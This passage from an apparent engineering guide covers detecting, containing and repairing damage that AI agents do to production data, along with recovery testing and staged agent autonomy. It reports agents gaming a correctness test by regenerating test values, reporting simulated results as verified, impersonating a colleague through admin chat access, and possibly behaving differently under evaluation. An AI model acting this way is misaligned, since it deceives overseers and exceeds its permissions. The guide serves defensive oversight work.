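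RAC would have handled this failure badly if nobody had listed a correction as the undo for a notice, because it would have treated the notice as having nothing to undo. Atomix could have held the notice until the refunds service had switched, if the team had put both steps in one transaction and required a successful test refund before committing. Without new software, the team could have notified the partner only after the marketplace's own services had used the new store for a day. The missing index would then have interrupted refunds for a few minutes, and the only people affected outside the company would have been customers waiting for a refund.

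## Finding the damage and repairing it without losing good data

Somebody was bound to notice the marketplace's failed migration quickly because it stopped the refunds service. An agent can also damage data without interrupting any service. Suppose a company with 2 million customers has an agent that merges duplicate customer records, and the agent starts treating any two people with the same name and birth date as one person. Each merged record has a valid name, address and phone number. The agent has permission to merge records, so the merges look normal in the logs and don't set off an alarm.

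Wrong merges are harder to repair than deletions. People keep working on the merged records, so a record may soon contain both the agent's mistake and a customer's correct new phone number. Each new backup also includes the damage, while the clean backups get older and expire. Nobody knows at first which copies to trust, whereas after the PocketOS deletion, Crane knew within minutes that any copy from before that afternoon was good.

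Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) repeats two illustrative examples from Rubrik. In one, an automated onboarding process revokes access for hundreds of active users, who would presumably complain within the hour. In the other, an agent that prepares quotes cuts the link between a deal and its customer account without any alert, and the missing link could go unnoticed until someone looks for the deal.

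Automatic checks may not catch such errors either. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. The agent made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and the result passed every correctness test. Similarly, a check on customer records can confirm that every phone number has enough digits, but not that it belongs to the right customer.

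### What to record beforehand

To repair the records, the company has to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. It can do this reliably only if it recorded the changes as they happened.

| What to record | Example | What people can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The merging agent, not the employee who started it | Everything this agent changed |
| Task | "Remove duplicates", with a ticket number | Other changes made for the same faulty reason |
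| Tool call and time | Merge, 10 November, 12:30:07 | When the damage began |
| Records changed | Customers 18,204 and 77,310 | Which records need repair |
| Earlier values | Both records in full | What to put back |
| Downstream copies | Mailing list built at 20:00 | What else used the wrong data |

The broker that holds the agent's credentials should write these entries, not the agent. Vanlightly recommends journaling, in which a system logs each operation before applying it. If the system then crashes, the log will include every change that was made, though it may also list one that wasn't. The agent also needs its own identity, because if it works under an employee's login, nobody can tell its merges from the employee's.

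The log needs only 20 megabytes of storage a day for the earlier values of 10,000 records, at two kilobytes each. But those values are personal data, so the company has to apply customers' erasure requests to the log as well as to its backups.

With this log, an engineer can list the agent's merges, find the first bad one and see which other systems used the results. The record of which data came from which other data is called lineage. Companies often keep lineage only for whole tables, because tracking every record is expensive. An engineer using table-level lineage would then have to treat every report built from the customer table since 10 November as suspect, including many that the merges did not affect. Lineage also doesn't show who read a merged record and acted on it, for instance by phoning the wrong customer.

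HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* gives an example of why a log of the agent's own actions is not enough. An agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce, a customer database. The planning system then recalculates the quarterly forecast, and a workflow in Jira, which tracks projects, reassigns staff. By the time the sales team notices the error, an account executive has added notes from a customer meeting to the opportunity. The agent's log would include only the downgrade, but the company has to correct all three systems and keep the account executive's notes.

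Many companies would struggle to trace all this. In a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders, 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct an agent's actions across systems (Faye, 2026, *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*). The sample is small, and the true share may be higher because some leaders may not know about their gaps. Researchers have also paid less attention to recovering from errors in the information agents keep between tasks than to storing and retrieving it, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a review of 435 related works.

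### Volume limits and alarms

A log is useful only once somebody suspects a problem. Until then, the damage grows with the detection time:

damaged records = records damaged per day × days until discovery

If the agent wrongly merges 10,000 records a day and nobody notices for nine days, it damages 90,000 records. The company can reduce the damage by limiting how many records the agent may change or by trying to catch the mistake sooner.

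Suppose merges normally affect 50 to 400 records a day. A daily limit of 500 would stop the agent early on the first day, but if nobody investigated, it could still damage 4,500 records in nine days. Reaching the limit should therefore also alert someone. The limit has to cover all of the agent's calls in a day, because otherwise the agent could split the work into batches of 400 and never reach it.

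The company's alarm on the rate of change should count each type of change separately, and preferably each agent's changes too, because an unusual increase in one type can look normal in the total. If people make about 27,000 edits a day in the customer database, another 10,000 merged records raise the total by 37%, which could also happen during a sale. But 10,000 is 25 times the normal maximum for merged records.

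But separate counts produce more false alarms. Suppose the company checks 200 counts every hour, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing its threshold for a harmless reason. That produces nearly five false alarms a day, or about 1,750 a year. If real corruption happens twice a year, people will soon stop reading the alarms. Checking once a day reduces the false alarms to about 73 a year but can delay discovery by up to a day.

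Planned work, such as a large import, also sets off alarms. The team can register it beforehand with the expected number of changes, so that the alarm goes off only if the actual number is very different. For an agent that removes duplicates, the company can let the alarm suspend the agent's write access until someone has investigated. A false alarm does little harm in this case, because removing duplicates can wait a few days. Suspending an agent in the middle of a failover would be riskier.

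Limits and alarms will not catch an agent that makes a normal number of merges but gets a few wrong. If 2% are wrong, a person who checks 50 random merges a day has about a 64% chance of seeing a bad one on the first day and about a 95% chance within three days. This assumes the person recognises a bad merge, which may require looking at both original records. Customer service can help by counting complaints from people who see someone else's details. One such complaint looks like a typing error, but three in a day suggest a wider problem.

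### Evidence that agents ignore

An agent reads the results of its actions, so it may notice its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happened in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It looked for where each error began, any evidence against it, and what the agents did about that evidence.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), agents had the evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

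An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the mistaken belief behind the old one.

Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake. According to *undo & selective replay*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, restoring and replaying any software won't cure a fault that occurs every time unless something changes first. The company therefore has to correct the merging agent's rule for recognising duplicates, including any copy in its memory, before turning the agent back on.

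Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which restoring the agent would not have repaired the damage, because the damage was in the chat system. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended.

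A language model, Claude, annotated the 95 runs. The researchers did not check its agreement with human annotators, though for 88 runs they could compare its answers with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. In 59% of those, its answer was within one step of the human label. The two labels mark slightly different things, so some disagreement is normal. The tasks were question answering and programming, not recovery work, and in 92 runs no agent changed a shared or outside system. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and go on to succeed.

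The findings are still a reason not to rely on an agent to report its own damage. The annotator judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, but nobody reran the tasks with such a reviewer. A separate program could check the merging agent's work by comparing each pair's email addresses and recent orders, which the agent may have seen and ignored.

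### Restore, selective repair or replay

The simplest repair is a full restore. Because it erases every edit made after the backup, it suits damage that affects most of the data or is caught before people have done much new work.

Selective repair keeps the current database and replaces only the damaged records. Engineers load a clean backup beside the live system and copy the old values across. This method suits limited damage that engineers can identify from the log, and customers can keep using the system during the repair. Records that both the agent and a person have changed are difficult to repair this way.

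Another approach is to restore a clean state, correct the fault and rerun users' later requests. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system that works this way and calls the steps rewind, repair and replay. A program between the users and the mail server logs each request, such as delivering or deleting a message, before the server processes it.

Suppose an operator installs a faulty spam filter that deletes good mail. To recover the mail, the operator rewinds the whole system, including its software and settings, to a snapshot from before the mistake, and corrects the filter. The system then replays the logged requests, and the corrected filter processes the lost mail. The log has to contain the requests rather than their results, because replaying the results would delete the same mail again.

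Replay can change things that users have already seen, so the system records what it showed each user and compares that record with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user read and deleted a message that the replay later changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. It also waits, typically four hours, before telling a sender that a delivery has failed permanently, which gives the operator time to correct a mistake.

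Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users. They estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logged requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes with a method that let the operator reverse the rewind, and eight seconds with one that did not. Replay ran at only 1.3 times the peak rate of incoming requests. Nine days of traffic at half the peak rate would take about three and a half days to replay, and users could read but not change their mail in the meantime. Most of the delay came from logging in again for each request, which better software could avoid.

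That test had no human operators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with people and found that it made the service more dependable, though some of its behaviour needed improvement.

Replaying logged requests is suitable when a fault made the software process valid requests wrongly, provided the company was already logging requests before the fault. It is riskier for payments and other requests that have effects outside the system, because replay could repeat those effects.

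### Repairing 90,000 merged records

Suppose the merging agent runs every day at 12:30, starting on 10 November, and each time combines 10,000 records into 5,000. At 11:00 on 19 November, a customer service employee realises that several callers have seen other people's details. By then the agent has run nine times and turned 90,000 records into 45,000. People have since made valid edits to 6,000 of the combined records, which came from 12,000 of the originals.

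The company keeps hourly copies for 48 hours, the last seven daily copies (made at 02:00), and monthly copies from the first of each month. The oldest hourly copy, from 17 November, contains 70,000 of the damaged records. The oldest daily copy, from 13 November, contains 30,000. Only the monthly copy from 1 November contains none.

A full restore from that copy would lose more than 18 days of work, or about 500,000 valid edits at 27,000 a day, plus the records of every customer who joined in November. If the company still had the database's change log since 1 November, it could replay the log up to just before the agent's first run. It would still lose about 240,000 edits, far too many for a repair of 90,000 records.

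For selective repair, only the records engineers take from a copy have to be clean. The copy from 02:00 on 13 November has 30,000 damaged records, but it has good versions of everything the agent merged later. For each day's merges, the engineers can therefore choose the newest copy in which those records are undamaged.

| Merged on | Records | Newest clean copy | Valid edits between copy and merge |
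|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November | 30,000 | Monthly, 1 November | About 4,200 |
| 13–16 November | 40,000 | Daily, 02:00 the same day | About 240 |
| 17–18 November | 20,000 | Hourly, 12:00 the same day | About 6 |

The last column shows how many valid edits the repair would lose if the company had only these copies. If the action log contains the earlier values, the engineers can restore each record as it was just before the merge and use the copies to check the result.

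The hourly copy from 12:00 on 17 November expires in one hour, and the daily copy from 13 November expires at 02:00 the next morning. The agent will run again at 12:30. The company should therefore extend the retention of every copy and revoke the agent's permission to merge before it investigates further. It should also pause the mailing list and other jobs that use customer records.

Of the 45,000 combined records, 39,000 have not changed since the agent wrote them. A repair program can split these back into 78,000 originals. As part of each change, it should confirm that the record still matches what the agent wrote, in case a customer edits it during the repair. It should also log its changes, and the team should try it on 100 records before running it on the rest.

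For the 6,000 edited records, the program compares each field's value before the merge, just after it, and now. If the field still has the value the agent wrote, the program restores the old values. If the field has changed since the merge, the new value is probably correct, but the program has to work out which customer it belongs to.

For example, two customers named Maria Lopez share a birth date. One lives in Denver and has a phone number ending in 11, and the other lives in Dallas and has a number ending in 22. The agent merged their records and kept the Denver address and phone number. On 15 November, someone logged in with the Dallas customer's email address and changed the phone number to one ending in 33. Nobody has changed the address since the merge, so the program restores each customer's old address. It gives the number ending in 33 to the Dallas customer and restores the number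 ending in 11 for the Denver customer.

If logins, payment cards or delivery addresses settle 4,500 of the 6,000 cases, people have to decide the other 1,500. At three minutes each, that takes 75 hours, or about a week for two people. The program also has to assign new orders to the right customer.

Replay would still require this work. A request to change the phone number refers to the combined record, so someone would have to decide which Maria Lopez it concerns. If a customer had called to correct an address that the agent got wrong, replaying that correction might make no sense after the repair.

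After correcting the records, the company has to rebuild the mailing list and any reports that used those records. It cannot recall letters that went to the wrong people, so it needs compensating actions such as apologies. Its lawyers should also decide whether it must report that customers saw each other's data.

### Tools that promise to rewind an agent

Several companies offer to reverse an agent's mistakes automatically. The function with the clearest limits is in Anthropic's software for building agents. According to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, it tracks changes an agent makes to files through three named tools and can restore those files to an earlier state. It does not cover customer records in a database.

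Rubrik says its Agent Rewind tool logs an agent's prompts, memory and tool use in a record that nobody can alter, links each change to its cause, and reverses only the agent's changes. According to the launch announcement, Rubrik uses its existing backup platform to restore files, databases, settings and code repositories. The tool therefore probably can't restore data that the customer doesn't back up with Rubrik.

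Rubrik went further in October 2025, promising instant undo "without any downtime or data loss". The same announcement said that the larger product, Agent Cloud, was in limited early access and lacked some features. Rubrik (2026) announced Agent Cloud's general availability on 18 February. Six months later, Rubrik (2026) wrote that nearly nine in ten security leaders want an undo button for agents and that "None have one yet", although it sells one itself. But a June press release carried by the news agency AAP reported that 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to roll back harmful agent actions. Both figures come from promotional material, so neither is a reliable measure of how many companies could undo an agent's actions.

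Rubrik's description of Agent Rewind relies on hypothetical examples and gives no measurements. It uses the Replit case to show what happens when there is no quick way to roll back, although Lemkin's rollback worked. In its main example, an agent drops a production database, and the tool restores it without undoing valid changes "made elsewhere in the environment". The example does not cover valid changes to the same record, like the new phone number in Dallas.

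Cohesity (2026) introduced Agent Resilience in September to protect and recover the infrastructure that agents run on. It supports Amazon's Bedrock platform, and Cohesity plans to add Microsoft's and Google's. The tool helps if someone deletes or corrupts the agent itself, but it doesn't repair records the agent changed. For those, Cohesity has a partnership with the software company ServiceNow. IT Supply Chain's *Cohesity & ServiceNow Deliver Real-Time Resilience for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the partnership's aim as precise recovery of data that a compromised agent has deleted or modified.

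HYCU, which competes with both companies, argues that recovery should establish what ought to be true now instead of just restoring an earlier state. This describes the problem better, though HYCU uses it to promote its own product. Before buying any of these tools, a company should ask the supplier how its product would handle Maria Lopez's new phone number.

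## Testing the design before and after agents are let in

A supplier's answer about Maria Lopez's phone number is unproven until someone tries the product on a damaged record. A company also has to test its own design, because an untested restore was a confirmed or probable cause in four of the five cases compared earlier.

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* recommends giving each test explicit objectives and success criteria, and running it in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also advises writing down the expected result before causing a failure. For example, the retailer might write that if an agent crashes while restoring the orders, a second agent will finish the restore without creating another database. Without a written expected result, people may call the test a success because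 the shop is running again, even if every customer received two emails.

### Six tests in order

The scheduled restore comes first, because a team should not break anything on purpose until it knows that it can bring it back.

| Test | When | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restore from backup | Every night | The copy loads in a separate account, passes the data checks and meets the RPO and RTO |
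| Try to destroy a sacrificial backup | Before any agent gets access, and after every change of permissions | The backup still restores after every attempt, and an alert reaches a person within 15 minutes |
| Interrupt an agent during a recovery | Before the agent may act, then quarterly | One restored database, no repeated messages or payments, and a log from which a person could take over |
| Give the agent a false alarm | Before the agent may act, then quarterly | No change to production |
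| Give the agent a stale picture of the infrastructure | Before the agent may act, then quarterly | The tools refuse every change that depends on the outdated information |
| Recover with every agent switched off | Before any agent gets access, then twice a year | People restore the service within the RTO, using their own credentials |

A sacrificial backup is a small throwaway copy with the same lock and retention rules as the real ones. A script running on the same machine as the agent, with the agent's credentials, should try to delete the copy, shorten its retention, switch off its lock, disable its encryption key (one made for the test) and give itself a stronger role. Asking the agent to try these things is less informative, because the model may refuse, and a refusal doesn't show what its credentials allow. The team should then restore the backup to check that it survived, because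 the replies to the script aren't reliable evidence. S3, for example, reports success for an ordinary delete that only hides a file.

This test also needs a control, which is a second, unlocked copy that the backup administrator should be able to delete with the same commands. If that deletion fails too, the agent's attempts may have failed only because someone misspelled the backup's name.

For the interrupted recovery, Jarmak lists five moments at which to stop the agent. With a restore request, these are before the agent sends it, after sending but before the cloud provider accepts it, after acceptance but before the reply arrives, after the reply arrives but before the agent's system saves it, and after saving. Stopping the agent between acceptance and reply is usually the most revealing, because the new database exists but the agent has no record of it. A replacement agent should find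 the database by its incident number and continue from there. The testers must not tell it what happened, since nobody would in a real outage. As a control, they can run a simple program that always starts again from the first step. This program should create two databases, and if it creates only one, the interruption probably came at the wrong moment.

The team could send the agent a false alarm that a healthy primary database has been unreachable for 43 seconds, the length of GitHub's network break in 2018. The agent may check another route or start restoring to a new instance, but it should not change production. An agent that never acts would always pass this test, so the team should also create real faults in the rehearsal copy, perhaps using 20 false alarms and 20 real faults.

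The team can give the agent outdated information, such as an old Terraform state file, like the one at DataTalks.Club, or a lag reading of two seconds for a replica that is 40 minutes behind. An agent can't always tell that information is old, so this mainly tests whether the tools check again before they act. Jarmak describes Sieve, a program that gives Kubernetes controllers outdated information and compares the resulting changes with those in a normal run. A team can run the same repair twice, once with current information and once with old, and compare every change.

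The company must be able to recover without agents, because an agent may have caused the damage or the same outage may have taken down the model's provider. A drill to test this should begin by revoking the agents' credentials. NIST says recovery staff should know their roles well enough to work without the written plan, which may be unavailable in the first few hours. Staff will find that harder as agents take over routine incidents, because they will get less practice.

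AWS recommends quarterly exercises with deliberate failures outside production, and warns that recovery mechanisms can work alone but fail together. Once the separate tests pass, the team could test the mechanisms in combination by sending a false alarm when the replica is far behind the primary and the agent has just restarted after a crash.

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than a limit the agent cannot get past. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. Testers should therefore send false alarms through the usual alert system, without labelling them as tests. The deletion test does not have this problem because a script runs it without the model.

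### What the DataTalks.Club restore test misses

After the deletion in February, Alexey Grigorev built a daily restore test, which he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. AWS makes its automatic backup at 02:00. At about 03:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program then runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in the email table. If the query works, the program stops the new database so Grigorev pays only for storage, and the previous day's copy is then deleted. He therefore always has a recent copy he can start if production fails.

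This test would reveal a missing or unreadable backup within a day, but it would reveal little about the backup's contents. If an agent replaced every email address with the same wrong one, the row count would stay the same. The merging agent in the earlier example would have lowered the count by only 0.25% on its first day. The example query also doesn't read the table with 1.9 million student answers, which would be the hardest data to replace.

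The test also has a gap because it uses the automatic backup, the kind that disappeared along with the database. Grigorev now keeps separate copies in S3 in case that happens again, but describes no test that restores them.

A better test combines several checks, because each one misses something.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | Missing tables and large deletions | Wrong values |
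| Checksums recorded when the backup was made | Damage in copying, storage or restoring | Data that was already wrong |
| Business totals | Lost or duplicated payments | Errors that leave the total unchanged, such as a wrong address |
| Known test records | The kinds of mistake that the records imitate | Mistakes that happen only to other records |

Business totals need to be checked against a source outside the database. The retailer can compare yesterday's payments in the restored copy with the total its payment processor reports. If both figures came from the same database, they could match and still be wrong.

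Known test records work best when someone designs them around a likely mistake. The company with the merging agent could have kept two invented customers who shared a name and birth date but had different addresses and orders. If the agent had merged them on its first day, the company would have found the fault in that night's check instead of after nine days. Test records should look ordinary to the agent, but the company has to leave them out of its mailings and sales figures.

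### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a restore fails with probability *p*, and one run does not affect another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, a team would still see 30 clean restores about 4% of the time, so 30 successes only just rule that rate out at the usual 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that they do not rule out is the solution of

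(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one run a night | Time needed at one run a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 4 days | 1 year |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 month | 7.5 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 2 months | 15 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 months | 75 years |

One failure in 30 runs raises the limit to about 15%. If the team finds and fixes the cause, it can start a new count, but it shouldn't drop the failed run and keep the other 29.

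The number of clean runs needed depends on the cost of a mistake. With the costs assumed earlier, letting an agent start a failover without approval is worthwhile if its error rate is below 62.5%, and four clean decisions in a row are enough to show that. For the restore in place, the limit was about one error in 41 cases, and it takes 122 clean decisions in a row to show that an agent is below it. A company can repeat the calculation with its own costs.

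The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble the emergency. Three hundred nightly restores of one database on a quiet network are weak evidence that 20 databases can be restored at once while a region is down. GitHub's daily practice restores before its 2018 outage never included a whole cluster. Several checks in one run also still count as one run. In a demonstration by Jarmak, an interrupted system passed all 13 checks after it recovered, and Jarmak concludes only that the system recovered properly in that trial.

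### Measures to track

Achieved RPO is the time between the failure and the newest correct record the team recovered. If a program writes a timestamp into the database every minute, the newest timestamp in the restored copy shows the loss to within a minute.

Achieved RTO runs from the start of the interruption until customers can use the service again, so teams that time only the restore understate it. In the retailer's second outage, the restore took 156 minutes. If noticing the loss took five minutes and checking the data took ten, the achieved RTO would be 171 minutes. The target was 30 minutes, so the design fails its first test.

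One remedy is a second replica kept an hour behind. If someone pauses it within an hour of the damage, it still has the orders table. Replaying up to 60 minutes of changes at ten times their original speed takes at most six minutes, and the interruption would then last about 21 minutes. The retailer still needs its backups for damage that nobody notices within the hour.

The share of agent actions with a tested undo is calculated over every kind of change that the agent's credentials permit, including those it has never made. If the credentials permit 40 kinds of change and engineers have successfully reversed 34 of them in a test, the share is 85%. The other six may include the most damaging ones. The target should be 100% for actions that an agent may start alone, and the company can reach it by removing permissions as well as by testing more undo commands.

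The time to revoke an agent's credentials runs from the decision to stop the agent until a system first refuses its request. A token the agent already holds may work until it expires, so measuring only the time it takes to click "disable", as people often do, can miss most of the delay. An agent that makes a call every nine seconds could make 100 more calls before a 15-minute token expires. A broker that checks every call can stop the agent at the next one.

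The last measure compares detection time with the shortest undo window:

margin = shortest undo window − slowest detection time − time to reach someone who can undo the damage

If a change can be reversed for 48 hours, the slowest detection takes 30 hours and reaching the right person takes four, the margin is 14 hours. If the agent can also make a change that is reversible for only one hour, the margin for that change is minus 33 hours, and the company has to lengthen the window or stop the agent from making the change. The slowest detection time matters more than the average, which can obscure slower detection at weekends. To measure it, a team can delete some of its invented customers at an awkward hour, without warning the people who watch the alarms, and record how long they take to notice.

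### Letting agents in by stages

An agent should get more freedom only after there is evidence that it works reliably with less. The numbers below are starting points. A company with few incidents will have to gather much of this evidence by testing the agent in a rehearsal copy of its systems.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read logs, measurements and the list of backups | The restore and deletion tests pass, and people can recover without agents |
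| Propose | Write a plan with exact commands and their undo, which a person carries out or approves | In 30 incidents, engineers have compared the agent's diagnosis with the cause they found, and they understand its usual mistakes |
| Act on reversible steps | Start listed actions alone, such as restoring to a new instance | 60 proposals in a row for that action without a harmful one, a tested undo, and passes in the interruption, false alarm and stale picture tests |
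| Act more widely | Start actions with some lasting cost, such as a failover within set limits | Enough clean runs for the cost of a mistake, and three months of reversible actions without a failed undo |

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, using only evidence from that class. For example, three hundred successful restarts do not show that an agent will fail over at the right time. At every stage, only people may delete backups or destroy encryption keys.

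An agent has to be able to move back a stage as well as forward. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to withdraw it after failures. After a model update, the agent should return to proposing until it passes the interruption, false alarm and stale picture tests again, because its record comes from the old model. The restore and deletion tests remain valid because they didn't involve the model. A change to the agent's permissions calls for a new deletion test, even if the model is the same. If an undo fails or nobody can explain a change, the agent should return to observing until engineers know the cause.

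People forget such rules when they are busy, and a provider may update a model without much notice. The company should pin the model's version where the provider allows it. The broker can also tie permissions to that version, so that a new version can at first only propose actions.

### What official texts say about testing

Most official rules on recovery testing are older than these agents. NIST scales the exercise to the harm an outage would do. A low-impact federal system needs only a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. A moderate-impact system needs a functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated environment and restore something from backup. For a high-impact system, the exercise must include failover to another site and full recovery to a known state. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and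 Capabilities* covers tabletop and functional exercises in more detail.

A site like DataTalks.Club would probably count as low-impact on this scale. A discussion would probably not have revealed that deleting the site's database would also delete its snapshots, because the owner believed they would survive.

EU law is stricter for financial firms. Article 11(6) of DORA (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans at least yearly, and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include switching to backups and standby systems. Some small firms have lighter rules, published on EUR-Lex, and must test backup and restore procedures at least once a year or after every major change to the plan.

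The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), which adds detail to the main law, requires tests to use "severe but plausible scenarios" and challenge the plan's assumptions. Where firms switch to standby systems, tests must also verify that these can run critical functions for long enough and that normal service can then be restored. Firms must report any deficiencies to their management body. Where relevant, they must also consider the failure or insolvency of technology suppliers, which would be a good reason to rehearse losing an AI model's provider.

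None of these testing articles mentions AI agents. A firm could reasonably treat giving an agent write access to production as a substantive change and test beforehand. The yearly minimum is far too low to measure reliability, because 30 results would take 30 years.

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, that covers AI agents. It is advice rather than law, and is more cautious than the stages above. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval where mistakes could do serious damage, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. A company that followed it closely would let agents observe and propose, but might let them start very little in production. The guidance also recommends tested procedures for detecting, containing and recovering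 from a compromised agent. For Australian government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* similarly calls for kill switches, rollback and a way to restore the last known safe state.

### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for a test record or a demonstration for each item, because a diagram shows only what the designers intended. The last column gives the most an agent should be allowed to do while the item is missing.

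| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | Limit while it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows everything the agent can do | A list made from its permissions and every key it can reach | No access |
| At least one good backup is beyond the agent's reach | The latest deletion test, followed by a restore | No access |
| Restored data is complete and correct | Thirty nightly results with checksums, business totals and test records | No access |
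| People can recover without agents | A timed drill from the past six months | No access |
| The company can stop the agent quickly | The time from the decision to the first refused call | Observe |
| Approval comes through a channel the agent cannot use | An attempt by the agent's identity to approve its own request | Observe |
| Reviewers read what they approve | The share of planted mistakes they rejected | Observe |
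| Every action the agent may start alone has a tested undo | The date and result of each undo test | Propose |
| Undo windows outlast detection and response | The margin for the shortest window, with the slowest detection time | Propose |
| Tools check current conditions and enforce limits | The false alarm and stale picture tests | Propose |
| An interrupted recovery does not repeat its effects | Results for all five interruption points | Propose |
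| Engineers can find and reverse one agent's changes | A demonstration on a record that a person has since edited | Propose |
| A new model version loses the old one's freedom | The broker's refusal of an action from an untested version | Propose |
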